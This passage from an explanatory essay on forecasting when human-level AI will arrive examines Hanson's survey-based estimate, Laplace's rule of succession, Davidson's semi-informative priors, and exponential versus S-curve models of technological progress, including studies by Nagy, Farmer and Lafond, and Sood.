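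Hanson's explanation, which comes from psychology, is that people thinking about something distant and abstract rely on simple theories and overlook messy details. They say they will have a happy marriage, but when asked whether next week with their present partner will go well, they start to think of everything that could go wrong. When human-level AI will arrive is an abstract question, whereas an expert who has spent twenty years on machine translation remembers exactly which problems nobody has solved. Hanson also thinks experience keeps people from getting carried away by a demonstration. In the 1960s, researchers assumed that a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they had not yet met the range of problems that chess leaves out.

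In 1983, as a physics student, Hanson read about dramatic new AI programs, mistakenly concluded that machines were close to outthinking people, and left for Silicon Valley. He says new programs have given people this impression in every decade since 1950.

### Why Hanson doesn't expect a surprise

AI might arrive early even if the average wait is long. Hanson doubts it will, because he thinks progress is rarely "lumpy", meaning that little of it comes in big jumps.

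Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, or about 10% over the next 20 years. If it requires thousands of small advances instead, the early and late ones largely cancel out. Hanson says the wait might then be 10% longer or shorter than the average, so it would last at least 180 years, and the chance of success within 20 would be practically zero.

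Hanson offers several kinds of evidence that most progress comes from small advances. The most-cited academic papers receive only a small fraction of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field, even mathematics, which has a reputation for great theorems. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but thinks it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

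He expects intelligence to follow the same pattern. Schools, companies and countries get most of their abilities from many specialised tools rather than general ones. If a mind also consists of many specialised tools, no single discovery will supply most of it.

This is a good argument against an overnight breakthrough, but a weaker one for a long wait, because smooth progress can be fast. METR's time horizon has doubled every few months over a succession of models, though no single discovery accounts for most of the rise. Small improvements can also have large effects once they pass a threshold. Hanson himself thinks our ancestors became somewhat better at watching, copying and controlling their movements until they could accumulate culture, and then far surpassed the other apes. A researcher who had measured each of those abilities separately would not have predicted this.

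### The forecast of 2150

A magazine later asked several commentators, including Hanson, for the year by which they gave a 50% chance that a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson answered roughly 2150. He wrote that the uncertainty was wide, but he was fairly sure it would not happen in the next thirty years and offered to bet on that. The answer probably dates from about 2022, because it mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as the systems then making the news.

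The 2150 date is earlier than Hanson's survey implies. From 1992 to 2012, a field moving at a constant pace would have had to cover nearly 13% of the distance to human level to reach it in 2150, and most of his experts said 10% or less. In the magazine, Hanson argued from pay instead. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines earn far more than computers, and computers earn far more than AI. AI's share of earnings had always been tiny and had risen very slowly, so he saw no reason to expect machines to displace people soon.

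The great advantage of pay over expert opinion is that it measures what AI contributes to the economy, so an impressive demonstration that nobody can use adds nothing. But the forecast still depends on how one extends the trend. In December 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about 0.02% of world output. If that share had grown from almost nothing in three years, linear growth would take about 15,000 years to reach 100%, while the fourfold annual growth of the time would take about six. The first estimate is no more believable than the second. Whatever happens after 2025, "rising very slowly" no longer describes the trend.

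In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize mention that Hanson likes this kind of extrapolation, but they reject the resulting estimates of centuries. They prefer to count the major abilities AI would need to transform the economy and ask how many it has gained in the past 10 or 15 years. This is also a fractional-progress estimate, but it measures progress in abilities instead of money, and it leads them to expect a wait of decades.

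Hanson has since found another reason to expect a long wait. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a blog post of his from about 2023, argues that innovation depends on the size of the world economy, which will shrink once the population does. He assumes that growth continues for another 30 years and then turns into steady decline. Let *D* be the time the economy used to take to double and *H* the time it now takes to halve. Over the whole future, the shrinking economy produces as much as the growing one would have produced in

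*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years.

The formula comes from setting two totals equal and solving for *T*. A growing economy's total output over *T* years is proportional to *D* × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1), and a shrinking economy's total output over all time is proportional to *H*. With a doubling time of 23.9 years and a halving time of 60 years, *T* is about 43 years. Adding the 30 years of growth gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar rate. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give totals of 58 and 92 years. After that, innovation almost stops, perhaps for centuries.

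Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before the pause, and *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, another of his later posts, gives it only an "off chance". If he also still holds his 2150 estimate, the combined forecast is much later than 2150, because reaching human-level AI would take 127 years of innovation from 2023 at the old rate, and his model allows at most 92 before the pause. The model assumes that AI short of human level won't keep innovation going as the number of researchers falls, which looks doubtful because AI already helps researchers at the leading companies.

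### Steady pace or steady doubling?

The survey's answers could imply decades rather than centuries. If a field has covered 5% of the distance and that share doubles every decade, it will reach 100% after 4.3 doublings, or 43 years. Starting from 10%, it takes 33 years. Counting from 2012, that gives 2055 and 2045, close to the dates AI researchers give when asked directly.

This calculation is slightly off because Hanson's experts measured progress from where their field stood twenty years earlier, when it already had some ability. Suppose that ability doubles every decade. After twenty years it is four times the original, a gain of three times the original. If that gain is 5% of the distance from the starting point to human level, human level is 61 times the original ability. Going from 4 times to 61 times takes 3.9 doublings, or 39 years. The correction therefore makes little difference,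 and the choice between a straight line and an exponential still changes the wait almost tenfold.

The experts' observations about acceleration should help to decide between the two. With steady doubling, a field makes twice as much progress in the second decade as in the first. In 2012, Mitchell, Shanahan and Hanson's conference colleagues had noticed no such acceleration, which supports the straight line. But this test is less sensitive than it sounds. In the example above, the field would cover 1.7% of the distance in the first decade and 3.3% in the second, a difference that someone who can only say "5 to 10%" for the whole period might easily miss.

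The answers also changed over time. AI Impacts summarises the survey as showing acceleration in only one subfield, but its table lists four people who reported it. Three of them answered in 2015 or 2016, and all three placed the acceleration within the previous five years. Among the people who answered in those two years, only Rossi reported a slowdown. The early answers are therefore good evidence about AI before about 2012 but poor evidence about the period that followed, when neural networks trained on large amounts of data took over much of the field. Hanson himself said his method works only while researchers face similar problems with similar tools. He told AI Impacts that if the regime changes, past experience stops being relevant.

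### The hidden assumption about computing power

In the twenty years before the survey, the computing power available for AI grew roughly a thousandfold, which helped the field cover 5% of the distance. A forecast that extends the experts' pace in a straight line for centuries therefore assumes that computing power will keep growing at the same rate.

Taken together, the answers in Hanson's sample imply a wait of about 372 years, and extending past trends that far gives absurd numbers. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. If that continued for 372 years, a given budget would buy 10^48 times as much computing power. The world economy had been growing at about 3.5% a year, which would make budgets about 10^5 times larger. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10^53 times as much computing power, even if AI's share of the economy never rises.

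Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations. With 10^53 times as much computing power, a developer could use 10^76. That is far more than all the brains in the history of animal evolution have performed, and evolution produced human intelligence without anybody designing it. It is also more than an ordinary computer could perform with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth, even at the maximum efficiency thermodynamics allows. It is very hard to believe that researchers with such machines would still be short of human level. If they would reach it much sooner, the share of the distance to human level they have covered must grow faster than linearly.

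But this reasoning weakens the case for a 400-year wait much more than the case for a 100-year one. At the same rates, computing power grows by a factor of about 10^26 in 180 years and about 10^14 in 100. A factor of 10^14 is still enormous, but nobody can say with confidence that it would be enough. AI Impacts has also summarised a larger and more systematic survey that asked Hanson's kind of question. Its answers implied a wait of about 142 years and included more reports of acceleration. For that wait, the same calculation gives a final training run of about 10^43 operations.

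A defender of the long estimate could reply that researchers lack ideas rather than computing power, and that multiplying the hardware by 10^53 wouldn't supply them. A scientist in 1950 with an unlimited computer, for example, would not have known what program to run on it. Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he has suggested that many good algorithms stay undiscovered until researchers have the hardware to explore them. Enough computing power can also partly replace ideas, because it lets researchers search through designs automatically, as evolution did.

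He could say instead that returns diminish, and that perhaps every thousandfold increase in computing power covers another 5% of the distance. Progress would then have been steady, as the experts reported, because computing power was growing exponentially. This explains the past well, but if it held for the whole distance, human-level AI would require about 10^76 operations, which the comparison with evolution makes implausible.

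A better reply is that computing power will stop growing long before it has increased by 10^53, because chips will reach physical limits and companies can't spend more money than exists. If hardware growth produced most of the past progress, progress should then slow down, and 380 years might be too short. This reply accepts that the old pace can't continue but denies that it must therefore speed up. It supports the long estimate only if human-level AI needs more computing power than people will have when growth ends, and the percentages in Hanson's survey don't show whether it does.

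### What is 5% of the way?

All this assumes that "5% of the way" has a definite meaning. Nobody has a unit for the distance between a translation program and a human translator. An expert could measure progress by the tasks machines can do, the research still needed, or the errors that remain, and each measure would give a different percentage.

Few people would say that an AI with all the mental abilities of a chimpanzee was 90% of the way to human level, since it could not read a sentence or follow an argument. But a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce humans. Someone judging evolution by visible abilities would have rated its progress as low until almost the end. If AI develops in a similar way, experts will report small percentages until shortly before it reaches human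 level. It may not, and the 1960s researchers who thought chess was most of the way there overestimated their progress.

Language is the clearest test so far of the straight-line extrapolation. Cardie's answer in 2013 was among the most optimistic in the survey, and at that pace the next ten years would have covered another 10% of the distance. By 2023, general-purpose language models could translate, summarise documents, answer questions about them and write working programs. That was surely more than a tenth of the distance that remained in 1993, though people can still argue about whether it amounted to human-level language ability. Progress in one subfield doesn't refute a forecast for all of them, and robotic grasping, where Dollar reported less than 1% progress, has not had a comparable decade.

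The answers differ so much between subfields that the estimate depends on how they are combined. If human-level AI has to wait for the slowest subfield, Husfeldt's answer implies a wait of nearly 4,000 years. Averaging the percentages would be no better, because superhuman timetabling does not make up for an inability to explain anything. For AI that matches people at *most* cognitive tasks, a subfield near the middle is the fairest guide, and physical skills such as grasping matter little. This supports Hanson's use of a typical answer, but that answer comes from only 14 people he happened to meet. One of them, Timothy Meese, studied human vision rather than AI, and another, Margaret Boden, gave a figure for no subfield in particular. The sample is enough to show that experienced researchers around 2012 thought they had a long way to go, but not to distinguish 100 years from 300.

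### Counting years of failure

The second route estimates the chance of human-level AI arriving in the next century without consulting experts. It uses only the fact that people have tried to build thinking machines since at least 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, and have not reached human-level AI in the 70 years since.

The classic answer is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely.

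The rule takes only a few steps to derive:

1. Picture the unknown chance as a random number between 0 and 1. Each year, draw another random number, and count the year as a success if the new number is lower than the first.
2. After *n* years there are *n* + 1 random numbers in all. Every year has failed only if the first number is the lowest of them.
3. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1).
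4. By the same reasoning, the probability of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
5. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of no success in the next *m* years, given *n* failures already: (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After 70 failed years, the chance of another century without success is 71/171, or 42%. A person who knew nothing else about AI should therefore not be surprised by a wait of more than 100 years. The same rule gives a 1.4% chance of success next year and a 22% chance within 20 years. The chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097. This resembles Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. The average wait is infinite because the probability of longer waits falls too slowly for the average to converge.

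Unlike Hanson's survey, Laplace's rule supports the long estimate without relying on anyone's sense of how far away AI is, so demonstrations can't inflate the result. The rule also corrects a common mistake about long records of failure. Seventy years without success are evidence that the problem is hard, and each further year of failure lowers the estimated chance of success in the next.

#### What counts as a try?

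The answer depends on arbitrary choices, including the starting date. A historian who starts with the ancient Greeks' stories of artificial servants, some 2,700 years ago, gets a median wait of about 2,700 years. Someone who thinks serious attempts began with the neural-network successes of 2012 counts only 14 failures and gets a median of 15 years.

The choice of trial matters even more. A year of research in 1960 involved a few dozen people with computers far weaker than today's, so it seems strange to count it the same as a year now. A trial could instead be a fixed amount of computing. If the total amount ever used for AI doubles every year, half of it dates from the past twelve months, and the early decades of failure hardly count. Next year will then bring as many trials as all of history so far, so Laplace's rule gives a median wait of one year.

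A compromise is to count each *doubling* of computing power as a trial. Suppose the largest AI training run has doubled in size 70 times since the 1950s and now doubles every six months. The median is then 71 more doublings, which would take about 35 years.

| What counts as one trial | Median wait | Chance of success within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 71 years | 22% |
| A doubling of the largest training run, now every six months | 35 years | 36% |
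| A fixed amount of computing, with the total doubling every year | 1 year | Over 99.99% |

The last row is no more credible than a century-long wait derived from calendar years. A decade ago, the same rule would have predicted that human-level AI would almost certainly have arrived by now. Each extra calculation is not an independent chance of success, because running the same inadequate program a billion times teaches researchers very little. Neither of the last two rows can hold for long if computing power stops growing so fast. But the table shows that "seventy years of failure" supports a long wait only if years are the right thing to count.

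### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed the most thorough version of this approach in a 2021 report. He called the results "semi-informative priors" because they use some information about AI research, such as when it began and how fast its resources have grown, but none about how well current systems work or how close they seem to success. The report's forecasts were for AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

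Davidson first changed the starting assumption. Laplace's rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore set the chance of success on the first trial directly. To choose it, he looked at other ambitious technologies that serious research fields had tried to develop, inventions that transformed society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures had stayed unresolved. He chose a central value of 1 in 300 per year and thought values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 were reasonable.

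With 1 in 300, the chance of no success in the next *m* years becomes (*n* + 299)/(*n* + *m* + 299), as if the record contained 298 more years of failure than it does. Applying this version to the 70 years since 1956 makes the wait much longer:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of no success in the next century | Median wait from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 42% | 71 years |
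| 1 in 100 | 63% | 169 years |
| 1 in 300 | 79% | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 1,069 years |

The more careful starting assumption therefore favours the long estimate, but Davidson's second change favours a shorter one. He also counted trials in research effort and in computing power. Because both had been growing quickly, the coming decades contained many more trials than the same number of past decades. Weighing the different versions together, he arrived at about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18%) and about 20% by 2100 (5 to 35%). For comparison, LEAP's experts reach 20% by 2039.

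Davidson's 20% by 2100 is probably the best-argued number supporting a long wait, but he offered it as what someone should believe before looking at AI itself, not as a full forecast. The comparison cases are also open to dispute, because people are more likely to remember ambitious technologies that succeeded than ones that were abandoned, and it isn't obvious that proving a conjecture resembles building a mind.

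A more basic problem is that the method ignores partial progress. It counts every year before success as a failure, whether researchers got nowhere or solved half the problem. Hanson had objected to this kind of reasoning two years earlier, from the sceptical side. He argued that a field that has taken decades to get halfway is much less likely to finish in the next five years than a constant yearly chance would suggest. By the same reasoning, if AI has already covered most of the distance, a constant yearly chance is too low and the estimated wait is too long.

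Evidence about AI's abilities therefore has to be added afterwards, and it can change the result greatly. The version with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives about a 5% chance of success within 20 years from 2026. Suppose someone judges that recent progress in AI is ten times as likely if human-level AI is less than 20 years away as if it isn't. The odds of 5 to 95 become 50 to 95, and the chance rises to about 34%. Starting from Laplace's 22%, the same evidence raises the chance to about 74%. If the evidence is only twice as likely, the two figures are about 10% and 36%.

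## Why would a technology grow exponentially or along an S-curve?

Hanson's estimate of several centuries assumes that AI advances at a steady pace, while the shortest forecasts assume that it keeps doubling or even speeds up. Each path has a different cause, and knowing those causes helps us judge the forecasts.

### The growth equations

Let *x* be the quantity that grows, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and let *t* be time. The expression d*x*/d*t* means the speed at which *x* is rising at a given moment. Exponential growth follows the equation

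d*x*/d*t* = *rx*,

where *r* is the growth rate. The speed is proportional to the amount already there, so *x* grows by the same percentage in every period. The doubling time is about 0.69/*r*, or 6.9 years at 10% a year.

Technologies usually grow exponentially because gains produce further gains. A chip company uses this year's computers to design next year's chips, and spends the profits from selling them on more research. But exponential growth can also happen without feedback, because many improvements are percentage gains. An engineer who wastes 5% less silicon saves 5% whether a chip costs a pound or a penny. A steady supply of such ideas makes costs fall exponentially.

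The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, adds one term:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*).

*K* is the ceiling, and the term in brackets is the share of the ceiling that remains. When *x* is tiny compared with *K*, that term is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When *x* reaches half the ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen to half of *r*, but its absolute growth is at its fastest. Near the ceiling, growth almost stops.

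*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses an epidemic to explain the mechanism. Each patient infects several others at first, then fewer and fewer as the disease runs out of people to infect. A product running out of customers behaves in much the same way. A technology approaching a physical limit also has to slow down, but not necessarily as gradually as the formula implies. It could improve exponentially and then stop suddenly.

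Growth can also be faster than exponential. One equation for this is

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*^(1+*a*), with *a* greater than zero.

The percentage growth rate is now *rx*^*a*, which rises with *x*. This could happen if a technology speeds up its own development so much that doubling *x* more than doubles the speed of progress. With *a* = 1, doubling *x* quadruples the speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

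In the table below, all three quantities start at 1 and initially grow by about 10% a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100, and the last column uses *a* = 1.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 6.9 | Infinite since year 10 |
| 40 | 55 | 36 | |
| 60 | 403 | 80 | |
| 80 | 2,981 | 97 | |

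Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last equation can hold only for a while, until some limit slows growth. It is still useful for thinking about AI that does AI research. The AI Futures Project's intelligence-explosion scenarios correspond to a positive *a*, and its slower scenarios to a negative *a*, which makes growth slower than exponential. At *a* = −1 the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *r*, so *x* grows in a straight line. Hanson's straight-line extrapolation therefore amounts to assuming that better AI does not, on balance, speed up further progress.

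### Progress that depends on growing effort

A technology can improve exponentially for decades just because people put exponentially more effort into it. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something depends on how many units people have ever made. In symbols,

cost = *B* × *y*^(−*w*),

where *y* is total production to date, *B* is a constant, and *w* measures how quickly costs fall with experience. Moore's law, in its general form, relates cost to the calendar instead, and holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Gordon Moore's original version was about the number of components on a chip.

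The two laws make the same forecast if production grows exponentially. If *y* grows exponentially at a rate *g*, Wright's formula gives a cost that falls exponentially at a rate of *w* × *g*. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared this prediction with data on 62 technologies and found a close match. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

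Spaceflight shows how progress would slow if the effort stopped growing. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, the cost of launching a kilogram has fallen by an average of 0.34% for every 1% increase in the total payload ever launched. If that total grows by 20% a year, costs fall by about 7% a year and halve every ten years. But halving the cost takes nearly eight times the total payload. If companies launched the same payload every year, then after ten years of launches the next halving would take another 67 years, and the one after that more than 500. On a chart against time, progress would flatten like the top of an S-curve, even though rockets had not reached any ceiling.

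AI progress probably depends on growing effort too. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a newsletter post, points out that the models that used the most resources got the best scores on one set of logic puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its most thorough setting, cost $8.08 per attempt, while GPT-5.1 at a medium setting cost 28 cents and scored much lower. Spending per puzzle can't rise 29-fold many more times. To the extent that AI follows something like Wright's law, a forecaster has to predict investment and computing power before extending any trend in ability.

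### What happened to other technologies

Nagy and his co-authors also tested how well several laws would have predicted costs. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on economies of scale did worse at short range. Two laws with extra variables also did worse because they fitted the past too closely, and one did so badly that the researchers dropped it. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

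This is good evidence that many technologies improve exponentially for one to several decades, but it is not evidence that exponentials outperform S-curves, because none of the laws compared had a ceiling. The longest series in the data covered only 39 years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar method to work out how far one can trust such a trend. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. The rates varied enormously:

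| Technology | Average change in cost per year |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% |
| Transistors | −39% |
| Solar panels | −10% |
| Milk production (US) | −2% |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% |

The 13 technologies they left out include nuclear electricity. Coal, which they discuss separately, costs about as much after inflation as it did in 1890. Their conclusions therefore apply to technologies that are already improving, and we can't use them to estimate how often a promising technology never starts to improve.

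For those that do improve, errors grow with the length of the forecast in a predictable way. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*,

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to measure the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the second from having measured the trend slightly wrong. With five yearly changes, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year. Using 16 cuts the 20-year error by about a third.

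Once the forecast horizon *τ* is longer than the period of past data *m*, error in measuring the trend adds more to the forecast error than the shocks do. METR's time-horizon series goes back to 2019, so if it behaved like the technologies in this study, this would happen for forecasts more than about seven years ahead. AI may well be harder to forecast than those technologies, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more.

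Over long periods, progress tended to be a little slower than the trend predicted. The difference was statistically detectable only for forecasts more than 11 years ahead, where data were scarce, but it is what we would expect if some of these technologies had begun to level off. Both studies cite evidence that computing, by contrast, has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

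Wright's law might predict better than Moore's law when production stops growing exponentially, but cases that could show this are rare. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

#### Steps instead of curves

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested S-curves directly, using data on performance rather than cost. They followed 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. For each year, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale, using the measure that mattered most to customers, such as light per watt. They held back the last five years of data and tried to predict them with several models, including one of their own, Step and Wait, in which performance stays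 flat for a while and then jumps.

| Model | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Step and Wait | 0.20 |
| No further improvement | 0.24 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| Bass (another S-curve) | 0.28 |
| Gompertz (another S-curve) | 0.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

Assuming that nothing would improve for five years gave better forecasts than any of the smooth curves. The S-curves beat the exponential here, but their lead disappeared when the researchers gave the models extra information, such as a technology's age and how many competitors it had. The exponential's error then fell to 0.30, the logistic's rose to 0.31, and Step and Wait's fell to 0.13.

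These results are more consistent with the smooth trends in the other two studies than they seem. An industry's average cost combines thousands of small changes, but its best product improves only when somebody releases a better one. Incandescent bulbs averaged almost 20 years between improvements, while magnetic storage averaged only 15 months. Over several decades, steps 15 months apart look much like a smooth curve. AI companies release better models every few months, so their progress should also look smooth over several years.

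Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies tended to improve faster than older ones. They suggest this is because more researchers, in more countries, now have more money and better tools. Arguments that AI will be slow based on the history of light bulbs or locomotives should allow for this.

### Users and performance

People who say that technologies follow S-curves are often thinking of adoption. The Bass model in the table was designed to describe it. The model assumes that some people buy a new product of their own accord and others buy it because they hear about it from existing users. Sales accelerate as more users tell others about the product, then slow down as fewer potential customers remain. The ceiling is the number of possible customers, which forecasters can often estimate in advance.

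A technology's performance has no ceiling as obvious as the one on its adoption. The number of households limited how widely telephones could spread, but not what a telephone could do. Speed of adoption isn't a good guide to performance either. In Knowledge at Wharton's *what makes emerging technologies click*, Rahul Kapoor discusses his research with Ron Adner, which attributes differences in how fast technologies catch on partly to the other products and services around them. An excellent electric car, for example, will sell slowly where there is nowhere to charge it.

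Distinguishing AI's capabilities from its adoption matters for AI timelines because most of the targets concern what machines can do, and the number of people using AI could level off while AI kept improving.

However, adoption affects technical progress because customers pay for research. If AI companies run out of new customers and can't charge existing ones more, they will have less money for the next generation of models.

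The usual explanation for S-curves in performance also involves money and attention. As Sood and his co-authors summarise it, a new technology improves slowly while engineers solve its initial problems, then quickly as it attracts researchers and funding. It finally slows down because it reaches its physical limits or because companies start investing in something else. The economist Joshua Gans argues that the S-curve marks the range of results open to entrepreneurs, depending on how much they explore new approaches and how much they exploit what they have, rather than a fixed property of the technology. A curve can therefore flatten because people have stopped trying, in which case it is weak evidence of what the technology could have achieved.

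### How S-curves add up, and why airspeed stopped

When one technology levels off, another may replace it and improve further. Suppose every new type of engine eventually performs ten times as well as the best version of the previous type, and a new type takes over every 15 years. Each type follows its own S-curve, but overall engine performance rises tenfold every 15 years, doubling about every four and a half years.

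A series of S-curves adds up to exponential growth only if each ceiling is higher than the last by the same *factor*. If the ceilings were 10, 20, 30 and 40 instead of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the total would be closer to a straight line. If each replacement technology took longer to invent than the one before, growth would gradually slow. Computing has sustained exponential growth so far, moving from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

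Aircraft speed records grew exponentially for about seventy years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at around 30 miles an hour, and the official record is now about 2,200 (3,500 km/h). Speed doubled roughly six times over that period, or once every 12 years. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the rise as three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it approached its limits and a better one replaced it.

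The change could be abrupt. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, added as much in one flight as the old trend would have added in 19 years. After that, the average was 129 miles an hour each year. In the 1960s, jet propulsion raised the yearly increase in the land speed record from 1.8 miles an hour to 164 (AI Impacts, 2019), and no car with driven wheels has held the record since 1964. In both cases, anyone who had studied only the older technology would have badly underestimated the speeds that followed.

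Nobody has broken the airspeed record since 1976. If it had kept doubling every 12 years, it would now be about 39,000 miles an hour, well above the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. No aeroplane could have sustained the old trend for this long.

The Astral Codex Ten post gives two reasons why the growth in aircraft speed ended when it did. The last generation of engines reached its limit at around 3,500 km/h, and there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second reason probably mattered more. In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane launched from a bomber in flight, flew about twice as fast as today's official record, which excludes air-launched aircraft. Faster flight was possible but expensive. At a given altitude, doubling an aircraft's speed takes roughly eight times as much power, and few passengers or air forces needed to go that fast.

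Airspeed is therefore a good example for people who expect AI to stall, since it shows that a long series of successful replacements can end. But it is weaker evidence about why AI would stall, because going from 2,000 to 4,000 miles an hour offered little reward, whereas an AI that could do twice as many jobs would be worth a great deal to its owner. If AI's series of replacements ends, it will more likely be because nobody can find the next method or nobody can afford it.

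### Exponential on what scale?

All these arguments depend on having a definite quantity to measure. Cost comes close, since it is measured in dollars, but even with cost Farmer and Lafond had trouble because a television today is a much better product than one from 1960. AI's general ability has no unit, so it is hard to say whether it is growing exponentially.

Many AI tests give a score in percent, which can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes this point about four charts in which Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, fitted exponential curves to test scores. One test measures how often AI's work beats that of human professionals. Its fitted curve stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and was doubling every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around 21 April.

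The post is right to criticize the exponential curves, but the charts don't support its conclusion that AI's improvement is slowing and logistic. A score has to flatten as it approaches 100%, whatever is happening to the ability it measures. A child who gets every question right on a spelling test may still be learning new words as quickly as before.

A little algebra shows how much the choice of scale matters. If a score *x* follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, then the odds of a right answer, *x*/(100% − *x*), grow *exactly* exponentially. Here is an invented example:

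| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | | 0.11 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 40 | 9 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 8.8 | 81 |

The two columns describe the same answers to the same questions, but the score has nearly stopped rising by the third year, while the odds have multiplied by nine every year.

Two of the best-known measures of AI progress differ in much the same way. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number, and each equal step up the index multiplies the odds of success on any given test by a constant factor. The index has risen roughly in a straight line, and more steeply since 2024. METR's time horizon has risen exponentially over the same period. METR also uses a logistic curve to calculate the horizon, but it measures a task's difficulty by the *logarithm* of its length, so each equal step in ability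 multiplies the horizon by a constant factor. A plot of the horizon's logarithm looks much like Epoch's index. Largely the same underlying progress may therefore look steady on Epoch's chart but seem to be taking off on METR's.

Reading the time horizon as a direct measure of ability leads to odd results, although one could argue that it is the truer measure because minutes have a real zero and employers pay for work by the hour. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of about 1.3, which sounds much more reasonable. The time people take to solve a problem is misleading in the same way. A mathematician may solve in a minute what takes a beginner a week, but few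 would say that the mathematician is 10,000 times as clever.

Whether AI is improving exponentially therefore depends on what is being measured. A forecast can avoid this problem by naming a definite threshold. If human-level AI required a horizon of one working year, for example, redrawing the chart on another scale would move the threshold along with the curve, and the two would still cross on the same date. The date does depend on which line the forecaster extends, and the better choice is the one that has stayed straight for longer and has a cause that is likely to last.

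## Can the early part of an S-curve be told from an exponential?

A trend can follow an exponential closely for years and still be the lower half of an S-curve. Forecasters want to spot the bend early because a curve that levels off below human level implies a very different wait from one that continues far above it. With accurate data, they can usually see the bend by the time the curve is halfway to its ceiling, but they mostly can't before then.

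### How small the early difference is

Take a logistic curve with ceiling *K*, and the exponential that it follows at the very start, when the ceiling is too far away to matter. When the exponential has reached *y*, the logistic has reached

*x* = *Ky*/(*K* + *y*).

Dividing both sides by *y* and rearranging gives

*x*/*y* = 1 − *x*/*K*.

The S-curve therefore falls short of its exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. The shortfall is 1% at one hundredth of the ceiling, 10% at a tenth, and half at the inflection point. The doubling time also lengthens, by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*/*K*). Here is what happens if it starts at four months:

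| Share of ceiling reached (= shortfall from the exponential) | Doubling time, as a multiple of the initial one | Doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 4.0 months | 14 months before reaching a tenth |
| 10% | 1.11 | 4.4 months | |
| 25% | 1.33 | 5.3 months | 6 months after |
| 50% | 2 | 8 months | 13 months after |
| 75% | 4 | 16 months | 19 months after |
| 90% | 10 | 40 months | 25 months after |

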